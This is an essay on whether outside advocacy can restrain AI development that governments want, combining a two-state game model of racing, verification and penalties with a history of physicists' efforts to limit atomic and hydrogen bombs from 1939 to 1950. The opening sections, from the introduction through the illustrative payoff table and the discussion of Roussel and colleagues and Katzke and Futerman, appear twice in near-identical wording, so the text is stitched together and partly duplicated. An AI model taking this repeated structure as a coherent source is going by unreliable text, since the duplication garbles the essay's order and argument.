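# Whether advocacy can restrain AI development that governments and militaries want

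## Why governments build dangerous technology, and how outsiders can influence them

Safety advocacy is organised effort by people outside a government's chain of command, such as campaigners, scientists, employees and companies, to limit or slow a dangerous technology. Physicists who had worked on the atomic bomb tried it in 1945. Later campaigns took aim at nuclear testing, germ and chemical weapons, landmines, and weapons that select and attack targets without further human action. The latest target is artificial intelligence (AI). In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, called for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds humans in nearly all cognitive work. The ban would stand until there was broad scientific agreement that the work was safe, and strong public support for it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders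 of modern AI research, signed the call, as Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) recount in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*

In November 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach artificial general intelligence. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues against that recommendation. Campaigners who want limits on AI therefore have to persuade officials who have security reasons to refuse, and they can't force those officials to agree. How often they can succeed anyway also affects how much priority alignment research should get, which is the technical work of making AI systems do what their developers or users intend.

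A government that wants a technology can buy it, compel a firm to supply it, or take over the work itself. An engineer who resigns or a company that declines a contract removes only one supplier. Only a government can make a limit hold for every firm, because only a government can search, fine or close a firm that ignores it. Private companies do most of the work on AI, so advocates need help from the institution they hope to restrain. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023) describes how strong this power can be. In October 2022 the US government barred the sale of high-end AI chips to China, including chips that foreign factories make with American equipment. It did this to hold back a rival, but the same kind of power could enforce a safety limit if officials wanted one.

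Restraint means choosing not to develop, test, deploy or use a technology one could have. A campaign can succeed on one of these and fail on the other three.

### The security dilemma

A government can want a dangerous weapon without being aggressive. No higher authority protects states from one another, so each provides for its own safety. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) described how many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe, and they arm in turn. A householder, by contrast, can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbours. Before 1914, Britain needed a navy big enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but such a navy could also seize Germany's colonies and trade. When Germany built its own fleet, British ministers saw it as a weapon aimed at Britain. Jervis thought they were partly right but largely failed to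 see the German side.

Jervis also reprints a British army memorandum of 1903 about a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The officer who wrote it considered what would happen if Britain alone built a line, if Russia alone did, and if both did, but not if neither did. He favoured building the railway because, although Britain would have spent a lot of money for nothing if both built, it would be much worse off if only Russia did.

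On this account, the strongest driver of the dilemma is what a country could lose by holding back when the other side does not. Americans who opposed a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb thought their country had enough of a margin to survive a Soviet lead, while advocates thought a Soviet lead meant near-certain catastrophe. Another problem is that a leader who sincerely wants peace cannot bind the next one.

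### An illustrative example

The numbers that follow come from no real case, and serve only to show how danger, trust and detection interact. Two states, A and B, each choose to Build a powerful technology or to Hold. If both hold, each gets 60. If both build, each gets 50. A state that builds alone gets 100, and the other gets 10. But if anyone builds, a disaster happens with probability *p*, and then both states end up at −100 in place of whatever they would have had. A's expected result looks like this:

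| | *p* = 0 | *p* = 0.1 | *p* = 0.2 | *p* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| A builds, B holds | 100 | 80 | 60 | 40 |
| Both build | 50 | 35 | 20 | 5 |
| A holds, B builds | 10 | −1 | −12 | −23 |

If A expects B to build, building is worth 50 − 150*p* to A and holding is worth 10 − 110*p*. Building is better by 40(1 − *p*), which is positive for any *p* below 1. Holding makes A no safer, because B has already exposed both of them to the disaster. If A expects B to hold, building alone is worth 100 − 200*p* and holding is worth 60, so A prefers to build when *p* is under 0.2. Below that level, building is better whatever B does. Both states therefore build, and each gets less than the 60 it would have had if both had held. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

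When *p* is above 0.2, neither state gains by building alone, so mutual holding is stable. Mutual building is also stable, because a state that expects its rival to build does better by building too. Jervis compares such cases to Rousseau's stag hunt, in which hunters would all rather share a stag but chase rabbits because they doubt one another. A should hold only if it thinks the chance that B will hold is above (1 − *p*)/(4*p*). This threshold is 75% at *p* = 0.25, about 58% at 0.3, and 25% at 0.5.

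Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, described an earlier game much like this one, which she called the "safety-or-suicide race". She gave it a 50% chance of doom if anyone builds, and at those odds each player does best by copying the other. If the chance of doom is very low, the game becomes an ordinary arms race, and if it is very high, nobody wants to build.

The size of the disaster matters as much as its probability. If it is valued at −1,000 instead of −100, the threshold falls from 20% to under 4%. Roussel and colleagues set the risk of catastrophe from racing at 15%, based on surveys of AI researchers, and vary its severity. They find that pausing serves each state's own interest once the catastrophe is severe enough relative to the prize. When they let one state be ahead, they also find a case that cannot arise between two equal players, in which the leader would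 pause out of caution but the laggard gambles on overtaking it. The paper is a preprint, and two of its seven authors list the Future of Life Institute as an affiliation. They acknowledge that the room for a moratorium (a temporary halt) looks limited at present.

Katzke and Futerman argue that people who favour a race have already accepted high estimates of its dangers. Losing control of a technology able to overwhelm a nuclear-armed rival would be ruinous, and the rival would have strong reason to attack the data centres before the work was finished. I think the argument is good against anyone who holds both premises. It is weaker against a government whose leaders expect a useful military edge and see little danger of losing control, because such a government is still below the threshold.

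## Why governments build dangerous technology, and how outsiders can influence them

Safety advocacy is organised effort by people outside a government's chain of command, such as campaigners, scientists, employees and companies, to limit or slow a dangerous technology. Physicists who had worked on the atomic bomb tried it in 1945. Later campaigns opposed nuclear testing, germ and chemical weapons, landmines, and weapons that select and attack targets without further human action. The latest target is artificial intelligence (AI). In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that developing it was safe, and strong public support for doing so (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*). Superintelligence means AI that exceeds humans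 in nearly all cognitive work.

In November 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach artificial general intelligence. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues against the idea. Campaigners for limits on AI therefore have to persuade officials who have security reasons to refuse, and they have no power to coerce them. How often such campaigns can succeed also affects how much priority to give alignment research, the technical work of making AI systems do what their developers or users intend.

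A government that wants a technology can buy it, compel a firm to supply it, or take the work over. When an engineer resigns or a company declines a contract, the government loses only one supplier. But only a government can make a limit hold for every firm, because only a government can search, fine or close a firm that ignores it. Private companies do most of the work on AI, so advocates need help from the institution they hope to restrain. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023) describes how strong a government's power over firms can be. In October 2022 the US government restricted the export of high-end AI chips to China, including chips that foreign factories make with American equipment. It did this to hold back a rival, but the same kind of power could enforce a safety limit if officials wanted one.

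Restraint is a choice not to develop, test, deploy or use a technology one could have. These choices are separate, so a campaign can win one and lose the others.

### The security dilemma

A government may want a dangerous weapon only to defend itself. No higher authority protects states from one another, so each provides for its own safety. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) argues that many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe, and they arm in turn. Before 1914, Britain needed a navy big enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any navy that could do that could also threaten Germany's colonies and trade. When Germany built a powerful fleet of its own, British ministers saw it as aimed at Britain. Jervis thinks they were right about the German fleet but often failed to see how threatening their own navy looked to Germany.

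Jervis also reprints a British army memorandum of 1903 about a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The officer who wrote it considered what would happen if Britain alone built a line, if Russia alone built one, and if both did, but he did not mention the case in which neither did. He favoured building the railway because Britain would waste a lot of money if both sides built, but would be much worse off if only Russia did.

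On this account, the strongest driver of the dilemma is the danger of holding back when the other side does not. Americans who opposed a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb thought their country had enough of a margin to survive a Soviet lead, while advocates thought a Soviet lead meant near-certain catastrophe. Another problem is that a leader who sincerely wants peace cannot bind the next one.

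### An illustrative example

The numbers that follow come from no real case, and serve only to show how danger, trust and detection interact. Two states, A and B, each choose to Build a powerful technology or to Hold. If both hold, each gets 60. If both build, each gets 50. A state that builds alone gets 100, and the other gets 10. But if anyone builds, a disaster happens with probability *p*, and then both states end up at −100 in place of whatever they would have had. A's expected result looks like this:

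| | *p* = 0 | *p* = 0.1 | *p* = 0.2 | *p* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| A builds, B holds | 100 | 80 | 60 | 40 |
| Both build | 50 | 35 | 20 | 5 |
| A holds, B builds | 10 | −1 | −12 | −23 |

If A expects B to build, building is worth 50 − 150*p* to A and holding is worth 10 − 110*p*. Building is better by 40(1 − *p*), which is positive for any *p* below 1. Holding doesn't make A any safer, since B has already exposed both of them to the disaster. If A expects B to hold, building alone is worth 100 − 200*p* and holding is worth 60, so A prefers to build when *p* is below 0.2. Below that level, building is better whatever B does. Both states therefore build, and each gets less than the 60 it would have had if both had held. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

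When *p* is above 0.2, neither state gains by building while the other holds, so mutual holding is stable. Mutual building is also stable, because a state that expects its rival to build does better by building too. Jervis compares such cases to Rousseau's stag hunt, in which the hunters would all rather share a stag but chase rabbits because they doubt one another. In the two-state example, A should hold only if it thinks the chance that B will hold is above (1 − *p*)/(4*p*). That threshold is 75% when *p* is 0.25, about 58% at 0.3, and 25% at 0.5.

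*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) describes an earlier game much like this one, called the "safety-or-suicide race". With a 50% chance of doom if anyone builds, each player does best by copying the other. If the chance of doom is very low, the game becomes an ordinary arms race, and if it is very high, nobody wants to build.

The size of the disaster matters as much as its probability. If the disaster is scored at −1,000 instead of −100, the threshold falls from 20% to under 4%. Roussel and colleagues fix the risk of catastrophe from racing at 15%, based on surveys of AI researchers, and vary how bad the catastrophe would be. Once it is bad enough relative to the prize, pausing is in each state's own interest. They also model a race in which one state is ahead. In one case that can't arise between equal players, the leader would pause out of caution, but the laggard gambles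 on overtaking it. The paper is a preprint, and two of its seven authors list the Future of Life Institute as an affiliation. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that the room for a moratorium (a temporary halt) looks limited at present.

Katzke and Futerman argue that people who favour a race have already accepted assumptions that imply high risks. Losing control of a technology able to overwhelm a nuclear-armed rival would be ruinous, and the rival would have good reason to attack the data centres before the work was finished. This is a strong reply to anyone who expects that kind of decisive advantage. It is weaker against a government whose leaders expect a useful military edge and see little danger of losing control, because they would still judge the risks low enough to justify racing.

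The example also assumes that two states are better off if both hold than if both build, and a government might disagree. In the game behind *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who both skip safety precautions earn 2 each per round, while two who both take them earn 1 each. Over the whole race, two careful players expect 59 each, while two careless ones expect 68 times their chance of escaping disaster, so taking precautions is better for the pair only if the accumulated risk exceeds about 13%. Officials who expect large economic gains from AI, even if rivals gain too, may think it better for both sides to build than for both to hold. They would then see no shared interest in holding until somebody convinced them of the danger.

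### Verification

Verification means checking that the other party is keeping an agreement. In the example, it can keep both states from building even when fear of disaster is too weak to do so. Suppose *p* is 0.1, so that each state would build if it could get away with it, and both have promised to hold. A then builds in secret. With probability *q*, B finds out early enough to respond by building too, and A gets the 35 of a mutual race. Otherwise A gets 80. On average, cheating gives A 80 − 45*q*, which is less than the 60 it gets if both hold once *q* is above 20/45, or about 44%. So a monitor that misses more than half of all cheating can still keep the agreement stable.

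A state must detect its rival's project early, because learning of it on the day it succeeds is too late. The required chance of detection falls as the technology becomes more dangerous, from 80% if it is perfectly safe to about 24% at *p* = 0.15.

Arms control (agreed limits between states on weapons, their testing or their use) is rare, though it ought to be common if imperfect checking is enough. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that fear of cheating cannot be the whole explanation, since a state can always let inspectors in. With good enough monitoring, neither side needs to trust the other. But inspections must reveal enough to expose cheating without revealing so much that the inspecting side would rather use what it has learned to attack or out-arm its rival. Sometimes no level of access meets both conditions. In their formal model, if inspections gave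 away nothing of military use, two states could always strike a deal, however great the temptation to cheat.

Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed inspectors. The agency that hid those programmes also ran Saddam Hussein's personal security, and his palaces were large enough to conceal weapons work. Searching the agency or the palaces would have revealed how to reach him, at a time when the United States was helping his domestic enemies and the CIA had penetrated inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and this mistake contributed to the 2003 war.

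Between the world wars, Britain refused inspection of its land and air forces partly because inspectors would have seen how small those forces were. The great powers did limit battleships in the Washington (1922) and London (1930) treaties, because spies could count ships that took years to build in the open. Later the superpowers could rely on satellites to count missiles in fixed silos, but not the smaller mobile missiles they set out to ban in the 1980s. American negotiators first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then concluded they could not accept them at home. A narrower arrangement worked, in which inspectors at one factory used a sensor that showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type and revealed nothing about the others. The superpowers signed the ban in 1987.

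AI is hard to limit through agreements between states, though scholars disagree about how hard. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compared 24 dual-use technologies, meaning those with both civilian and military uses. Agreements almost never emerged where the military version looked like the civilian one and the technology was also used throughout the economy and armed forces. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone". They expect AI to fall into it and suggest that states limit behaviour instead of capabilities. Katzke and Futerman argue that a superintelligence project would avoid the dead zone because it would stand out from ordinary AI and have few ties to the economy, but whether it would stay so separate from commercial AI is much less certain than they suggest. Much of the disagreement is about what an agreement would cover. Military software looks like any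 other software, and a state can change it after the inspectors leave, as Lamberth and Scharre point out. Training the largest models, however, takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks, and inspectors can count chips.

### What outsiders can change

Jervis names three kinds of change that make cooperation more likely: better results from cooperating (or a smaller loss if the other side cheats), worse results from not cooperating, and a stronger expectation that the other side will cooperate. Outsiders can bring these about in several ways, each of which affects a different part of the example.

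Outsiders can persuade officials that the technology is more dangerous than they thought, which raises the officials' estimate of *p*. Grace thinks this could sometimes be enough. Hardly anybody eats sand, even though no treaty forbids it, because people know it is bad for them. But both governments have to be persuaded. If A's leaders put *p* at 0.3 and B's put it at 0.1, B builds anyway, and A, expecting that, builds too. Expert networks therefore matter, because specialists in several countries who share a diagnosis can each take it to their own government.

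A campaign can also increase the political penalty for building, through lost votes, strained alliances or stigma, without changing beliefs about the danger. At *p* = 0.1, a penalty of more than 20 on each side makes mutual holding stable. But if only A's public can impose one, B builds whatever A does. A penalty of 25 is then too small to stop A, which builds as well and bears the penalty. A penalty of 40 makes A hold, but B builds alone and gets a payoff of 80. Officials who resist a campaign at home usually have something like this in mind, and the arithmetic supports them unless the rival faces pressure too. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof counts advocacy and public opinion among the influences on weapons bans but calls them "far from decisive", and *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a study from the Washington think tank CNAS, repeats that judgement.

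Technically trained outsiders can supply verification methods. In the example, better verification raises *q*, which can keep an agreement stable even when neither government fears the technology much. A device like the missile sensor of the 1980s also reduces how much inspections reveal. Coe and Vaynman argue that this exposure is usually the main obstacle to an agreement.

Skilled people can refuse to do the work. A project without its best staff finishes later or performs worse, and if that cuts the prize for building alone from 100 to below about 78, holding is stable at *p* = 0.1. Delay also gives the other side longer to notice. But a government can hire replacements, and refusals concentrated in one country give another the lead. Grace reports a related worry that criticism mostly discourages the most careful companies. She answers that advocates wrongly assume they can reach people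 in only one country. She had written to about a thousand machine-learning researchers in Asia, and perhaps a hundred replied.

Finally, advocates can give an argument to officials who already favour a limit. Two-player game models leave out this route because they treat each government as a single decision-maker. Soviet leaders accepted inspections in the 1980s partly because they came to believe that their generals' secrecy was protecting bureaucratic excess and incompetence more than military strength. A change of leadership or a period of unrest can create such an opening, according to New Books Network's summary of Jane Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026). An outside group can then help quickly if it has its evidence and draft text ready. Its contribution may be no more than an option that officials have left out, as the Seistan memorandum left out the option of neither side building.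 Historians will find this kind of influence the hardest to prove, since those officials might have won without help.

### Judging whether advocacy worked

When a government adopts a limit that a campaign had demanded, the campaign may have had little influence on the decision. Three questions help determine how much it had.

CNAS considers military value the most important factor in predicting whether arms control succeeds. States have largely renounced chemical weapons but kept nuclear weapons, which cause far more suffering. A ban on something armies had little use for is therefore weak evidence that advocates could restrain something armies prize. But CNAS warns against assuming that banned weapons were useless. Gas has some military value simply because it forces enemy troops to fight in masks, which restrict their sight and breathing.

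Restraint alone doesn't show that advocacy worked, because governments may hold back for reasons of cost or strategy. Two governments that both put *p* at 0.25 and trust each other would hold back even if nobody protested. A main motive for the Washington naval treaty was to avoid an expensive arms race. In war, much of the restraint comes from fear of retaliation. Lamberth and Scharre cite James Morrow's study of 48 interstate wars between 1900 and 1991, which found that reciprocity was the key to compliance and that unilateral restraint was rare. Good evidence that advocacy mattered would be a decision against military advice, records in which officials give the campaign as a reason, or a different choice by a rival government that faced no such pressure.

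Even a limit that collapses after twelve years may be worth a great deal if people use the delay to make the technology safer. The naval treaties suppressed competition in large warships until the mid-1930s, when political change in Germany and Japan ended them. Other limits have collapsed much sooner. Britain and Germany both began the Second World War trying to avoid bombing cities, but that lasted only until August 1940, when German aircraft bombed central London by mistake.

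## Scientists and the atomic and hydrogen bombs, 1939–1950

Between 1939 and 1950, physicists who understood nuclear weapons better than any official tried several times to limit them. They withheld research results, petitioned a president, lobbied Congress, drafted a plan for international control and advised against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. They succeeded twice, on secrecy in 1940 and on domestic law in 1946, but neither success required the United States to give up a weapon.

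### Keeping fission secret, 1939–1940

In December 1938, chemists in Berlin found that a neutron can split a uranium nucleus, a process physicists soon called fission. If each split releases more than one neutron, the splits can multiply in a chain reaction, and the energy might drive a power station or a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had left Germany in 1933, had thought of such a reaction years earlier and had assigned a patent on it to the British Admiralty to keep it from the public, as he recalled in *Reminiscences* (Szilard, 1968).

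When Leo Szilard heard about fission in January 1939, he urged colleagues at Columbia University in New York to keep their work on it secret. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist there, answered "Nuts!", according to *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976). Fermi doubted that a chain reaction would work, and he thought publishing was a basic part of scientific ethics.

By March, groups at Columbia and in Paris had each found that fission released neutrons. Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris published at once. At Columbia, Szilard and Edward Teller argued for secrecy, Fermi agreed to abide by the majority, and the group asked the *Physical Review* to hold its papers. Victor Weisskopf, another refugee physicist, then cabled Paris to propose that physicists keep submitting papers to journals to establish who had made each discovery first, but that the journals delay printing them. Laboratories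 in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately.

Two prominent British physicists promised their support, and a group in Washington agreed to withhold its results. Niels Bohr, the senior Danish physicist, doubted that anyone could keep such a secret but drafted a letter asking his institute to wait. Joliot refused. He believed in open science, thought a bomb was many years away, and feared losing credit and research money to rivals who published. A mistaken American press release had also convinced his team that the news was already out. As far as the French knew, only two refugees were behind the plan, and Weart suggests the French might have taken it more seriously if it had come from Fermi or Bohr.

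The Columbia group then released its papers. On 22 April the French team published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission, above the true figure of about 2.5, and many physicists concluded that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and official research began in both countries.

Szilard kept pressing for secrecy. In February 1940 he held back his own paper on how a reactor might work, and that spring he persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to hold back one predicting the element later named plutonium. When Szilard asked Fermi to withhold a measurement of how few neutrons carbon absorbs, Fermi lost his temper, but he complied after George Pegram, the senior physicist at Columbia, asked him too. The government's uranium committee did nothing about secrecy, and an admiral at one of its meetings suggested that the scientists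 censor themselves.

In June 1940 two Berkeley physicists published a discovery that was the first step towards plutonium, without having seen its connection with weapons. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin then asked journal editors to send every paper on fission to a committee of physicists before printing it. The editors agreed, and within weeks the committee controlled everything that American physicists published on the subject. Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit as the German army was defeating France that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier.

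It is uncertain how much this hurt the German programme. A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. In January 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe measured graphite, a form of carbon, and concluded that it absorbed too many. German scientists turned to heavy water instead and never had enough of it. Weart suggests that Fermi's figure for graphite could have led them to a different approach, and that the decision to withhold it might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

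Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, give reasons to doubt this. Bothe did overestimate how many neutrons pure carbon absorbs, by a factor of more than two. But he was testing the purest graphite that German industry made in quantity, and its impurities were equivalent to about 6.6 parts per million of boron, a strong neutron absorber, compared with about 1.4 in the best American graphite. American manufacturers could use exceptionally pure petroleum coke from Pennsylvania, while Germany's imports of American coke had stopped in January 1940. Bothe was therefore right that German graphite was impractical.

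According to EPJ's *Revisiting the failure of Germany's wartime nuclear program*, Fermi got equally discouraging test results in January 1941, and graphite became workable only after the Americans found the purer coke later that year. So even Fermi could not be sure from the figure he withheld in 1940 that graphite would work. If he had published it, German physicists might have looked harder for pure graphite, but they would still have had to make it. The secrecy probably explains only a small part of Germany's failure.

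Szilard was trying to slow Germany, and he wanted the American government to move faster. In the summer of 1939 he had drafted Albert Einstein's letter telling President Roosevelt that a bomb might be possible. American officials had no reason to resist a secrecy scheme that hindered an enemy without burdening them.

### The decision to use the bomb, 1945

By the spring of 1945 Germany was close to defeat, and Szilard began to question the purpose of his work. He was at the Chicago laboratory of the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, which he had helped to start out of fear of a German bomb. Others had already warned about the years after the war. Bohr met Churchill in May 1944 and Roosevelt in August, and proposed telling the Soviet Union about the bomb and negotiating joint control of it. In September the two leaders agreed to keep the bomb secret. That month Vannevar Bush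 and James Conant, who directed American wartime science, advised Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, that other countries could catch up within four years (Zaidi and Dafoe 2021, *International Control of Powerful Technology*). Their estimate was close, as the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after the first American test.

Szilard wrote a memorandum warning Roosevelt of an arms race with the Soviet Union, but Roosevelt died before it reached him. President Truman's office sent Szilard to James Byrnes, who was about to become Secretary of State. Szilard argued that using or even testing the bomb would start the race. Byrnes replied that General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, had told him Russia had no uranium. He also said Congress would want results for the two billion dollars it had spent, and he thought a show of American power might make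 the Soviet Union easier to manage in eastern Europe. Szilard doubted the claim about uranium and was appalled by the argument about eastern Europe. He later accepted that keeping the bomb secret would have served no purpose, because governments do not form policies until someone pressures them.

The army objected to the visit. To calm things down, Arthur Compton, who directed the Chicago laboratory, set up a committee under the physicist James Franck to consider how to use the bomb. In June Franck's committee warned that a surprise attack on Japan would start an arms race and destroy the trust needed for an international agreement. It proposed first demonstrating the bomb without mass slaughter. Its members rushed the report to Washington for Stimson, but Szilard never learned whether Stimson saw it. On 1 June, Stimson's advisory group, the Interim Committee, had already recommended using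 the bomb on Japan without warning. The Interim Committee's scientific panel consisted of Compton, Fermi, Lawrence and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of the Los Alamos laboratory, which designed the bomb. In mid-June the panel reported that it could propose no demonstration likely to end the war.

By then Szilard expected to lose, but he wanted scientists to record their moral objection to bombing cities. At Chicago, 59 people signed his petition of 3 July, including the leading physicists but hardly any chemists. The chemists told him that the only question was which course would save more lives. He drafted a milder version, dated 17 July, and its 70 signers asked Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had seen detailed surrender terms and refused them.

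Franck and others would sign only if the petition went through official channels, and Szilard gave way. On 24 July Compton sent it to Colonel Kenneth Nichols with a poll of 150 Chicago scientists, whose most common choice was a military demonstration in Japan followed by another chance to surrender. Nichols passed the papers to Groves on 25 July, the day the army ordered the first bomb dropped. Groves kept them until 1 August, then had them delivered to Stimson's office. Truman was at the Potsdam conference in Germany, and he was still at sea on his way home when the bomb fell on Hiroshima on 6 August. Gordon Arneson, the secretary of the Interim Committee, wrote in 1946 that officials saw no useful purpose in forwarding the petition because the proper authorities had already settled the question.

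Faster delivery would probably not have changed the decision. The officials had already heard the case for a demonstration, and four of the project's most eminent scientists had told them it would not work. Secrecy also prevented Szilard from appealing to Congress or the press, so officials faced no political penalty for ignoring him.

### Civilian control, 1945–1946

After the war, the scientists could speak in public, and their advocacy was much more successful. In October 1945 Congress was considering the War Department's May–Johnson bill, which would have put atomic energy under a part-time commission on which military officers could serve, with heavy penalties for breaches of secrecy. The House Military Affairs Committee heard only supporters and closed its hearings after one day. Officials had asked the scientists not to discuss the bomb in public, and the scientists had assumed this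 was to protect delicate negotiations with other countries. Compton then told them that the War Department wanted to avoid "unnecessary discussions" in Congress.

Szilard gave the story to the *Chicago Sun* and went to Washington with Edward Condon, a physicist at Westinghouse. Robert Lamb, a lobbyist for a trade-union federation, advised them and introduced them to members of Congress who might help. Scientists at Chicago and at the uranium plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, organised against the bill and attracted press attention. Scientists at Los Alamos, under Oppenheimer's influence, supported it. The committee had to reopen its hearings, and Szilard testified.

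The campaign also found officials who disliked the bill. Harold Ickes, the Secretary of the Interior, complained that the War Department had left it with him for half a day and then taken it away. James Newman, who worked in the office steering the bill through Congress, thought it was a bad bill. The navy had no particular view. In December Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill for civilian control, and Truman signed a version of it, the Atomic Energy Act, on 1 August 1946.

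The Act transferred the laboratories, plants and stocks of bomb material from the army to an Atomic Energy Commission of five civilians. It set no limit on the number or power of the bombs the country could build and left those decisions to the president. Zaidi and Dafoe put the American arsenal at fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 and more than 100 in 1949.

The scientists did not escape secrecy either, because the Act put nearly all data on bombs and bomb materials under government control. An excerpt from a 2019 book by Rosenthal and Stern, reprinted in AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, explains why secrecy failed to stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb. Soviet spies had already obtained wartime secrets, the country had scientists able to use them, and the attack on Hiroshima had revealed the most important secret,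 that a bomb was possible.

### The Baruch Plan

Many of the same scientists believed that one country could not keep the bomb to itself for long and that only international control would prevent an arms race. Byrnes had come to favor negotiation by the end of 1945 because he had found, as Zaidi and Dafoe describe, that the bomb did not help him in talks with the Soviet Union. Szilard and the Franck committee had not persuaded him. Stalin agreed in December to a United Nations commission on atomic energy. Byrnes asked a committee under Dean Acheson, his deputy, to prepare an American position, and Acheson turned to a group of consultants led by David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power agency. Oppenheimer was the group's most influential member.

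The Acheson–Lilienthal report appeared in March 1946. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, its consultants thought inspection alone would fail because inspectors would not know enough to recognise new threats. They proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations that would own and run the world's uranium mines, refineries and every plant that could help make a weapon. It would also carry out its own weapons research. Countries could operate power stations on "denatured" fuel, which the consultants wrongly believed nobody could turn into bombs. The authority would spread its plants among several countries so that no state would have a large advantage if the scheme collapsed. The United States would hand over its bombs and factories in stages, and would keep making bombs until the authority existed.

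Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan. On 14 June 1946 Baruch told the UN commission that its members had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams, 2005). Under his changes to the consultants' plan, private companies could keep most mining and refining, and a survey of Soviet uranium would take place before the United States revealed anything comparable. Violators would face swift punishment, possibly including atomic attack, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto it.

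Five days later Andrei Gromyko presented a Soviet plan with the opposite order. States would ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months, each country would punish its own violators, and the Security Council veto would stay. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to reveal its resources while the Americans still had bombs and could back out with little to lose. Under Gromyko's, the United States, the only country with atomic weapons, would have had to give them up before it had much assurance that nobody else was making any.

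Much of the public argument concerned the veto, though Zaidi and Dafoe consider it probably worthless strategically. If the agreement broke down, the only real sanction would be the threat of war, which a Soviet veto could not remove. In December 1946, ten members of the commission voted for the American plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. The commission admitted deadlock in May 1948, and talks stopped in November 1949.

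Historians disagree about why the Baruch Plan failed. One explanation is that Baruch's terms were to blame. Shane Maddock calls the plan an obvious propaganda ploy, and Wu (1972), in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for the US Congress, faults American officials for relying too heavily on a technical scheme and paying too little attention to Soviet requirements. Another explanation is that no terms would have worked. The Soviet Union had sped up its own bomb project after Hiroshima, and Zaidi and Dafoe think it made its counterproposal for propaganda and perhaps to learn about the American programme. They call the failure overdetermined, meaning that several causes were each enough to produce it, but they note that historians have done relatively little work on the Soviet side.

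The second explanation is stronger. Baruch's changes made the plan worse for Stalin, but even the original would have put foreign managers in Soviet mines and factories while the United States kept its bombs for years. Coe and Vaynman's argument about inspections applies here too, since the survey that would have reassured Washington would also have shown American planners what to target. But nobody put the original plan to Stalin, so the evidence that he would have rejected it is indirect.

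### The hydrogen bomb

In September 1949, American aircraft collected radioactive debris from the first Soviet atomic test, and Truman announced the discovery that month. Teller, Lawrence and Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, began pressing for a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb. Such a weapon uses a fission bomb to fuse forms of hydrogen, and its power has no fixed limit.

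The Commission consulted its General Advisory Committee, a group of scientists and engineers under Oppenheimer. The 1946 Act had created the committee, which gave scientists the official channel to the government that they had lacked in 1945. Eight of its nine members met at the end of October, and all eight opposed a crash programme.

In 1949, the Atomic Energy Commission's General Advisory Committee advised against developing the hydrogen bomb, partly for technical and military reasons. The committee gave the bomb a better than even chance of success within five years, but no workable design existed, and making its fuel would use reactor capacity that could produce plutonium for ordinary atomic bombs. A weapon of that size was useful mainly against large cities, so using it would kill far more civilians. The committee recommended making more atomic bombs instead, including small ones for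 the battlefield.

Six members, including Oppenheimer and Conant, added that the country should never build the hydrogen bomb. They argued that if the Soviet Union built one and used it, the American stock of atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate. Fermi and Isidor Rabi wrote separately that the weapon was "an evil thing considered in any light". They wanted Truman to invite other countries to pledge not to develop it. They thought the pledge could work without inspectors, because a country would have to test the bomb before relying on it, and other countries could probably detect the test.

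Three of the five commissioners, Lilienthal among them, also opposed going ahead with the hydrogen bomb. But the Joint Chiefs of Staff said it would be intolerable for the Soviet Union alone to have it. Senator McMahon, whose bill had given civilians control of atomic energy, lobbied Truman to build it. Acheson, now Secretary of State, could not see how setting an example would persuade a paranoid adversary to disarm. On 31 January 1950 he, Lilienthal and the Secretary of Defense met Truman for a few minutes. By Arneson's account, Truman asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, was told they could, and said there was no choice. Truman announced the same day that work on it would continue.

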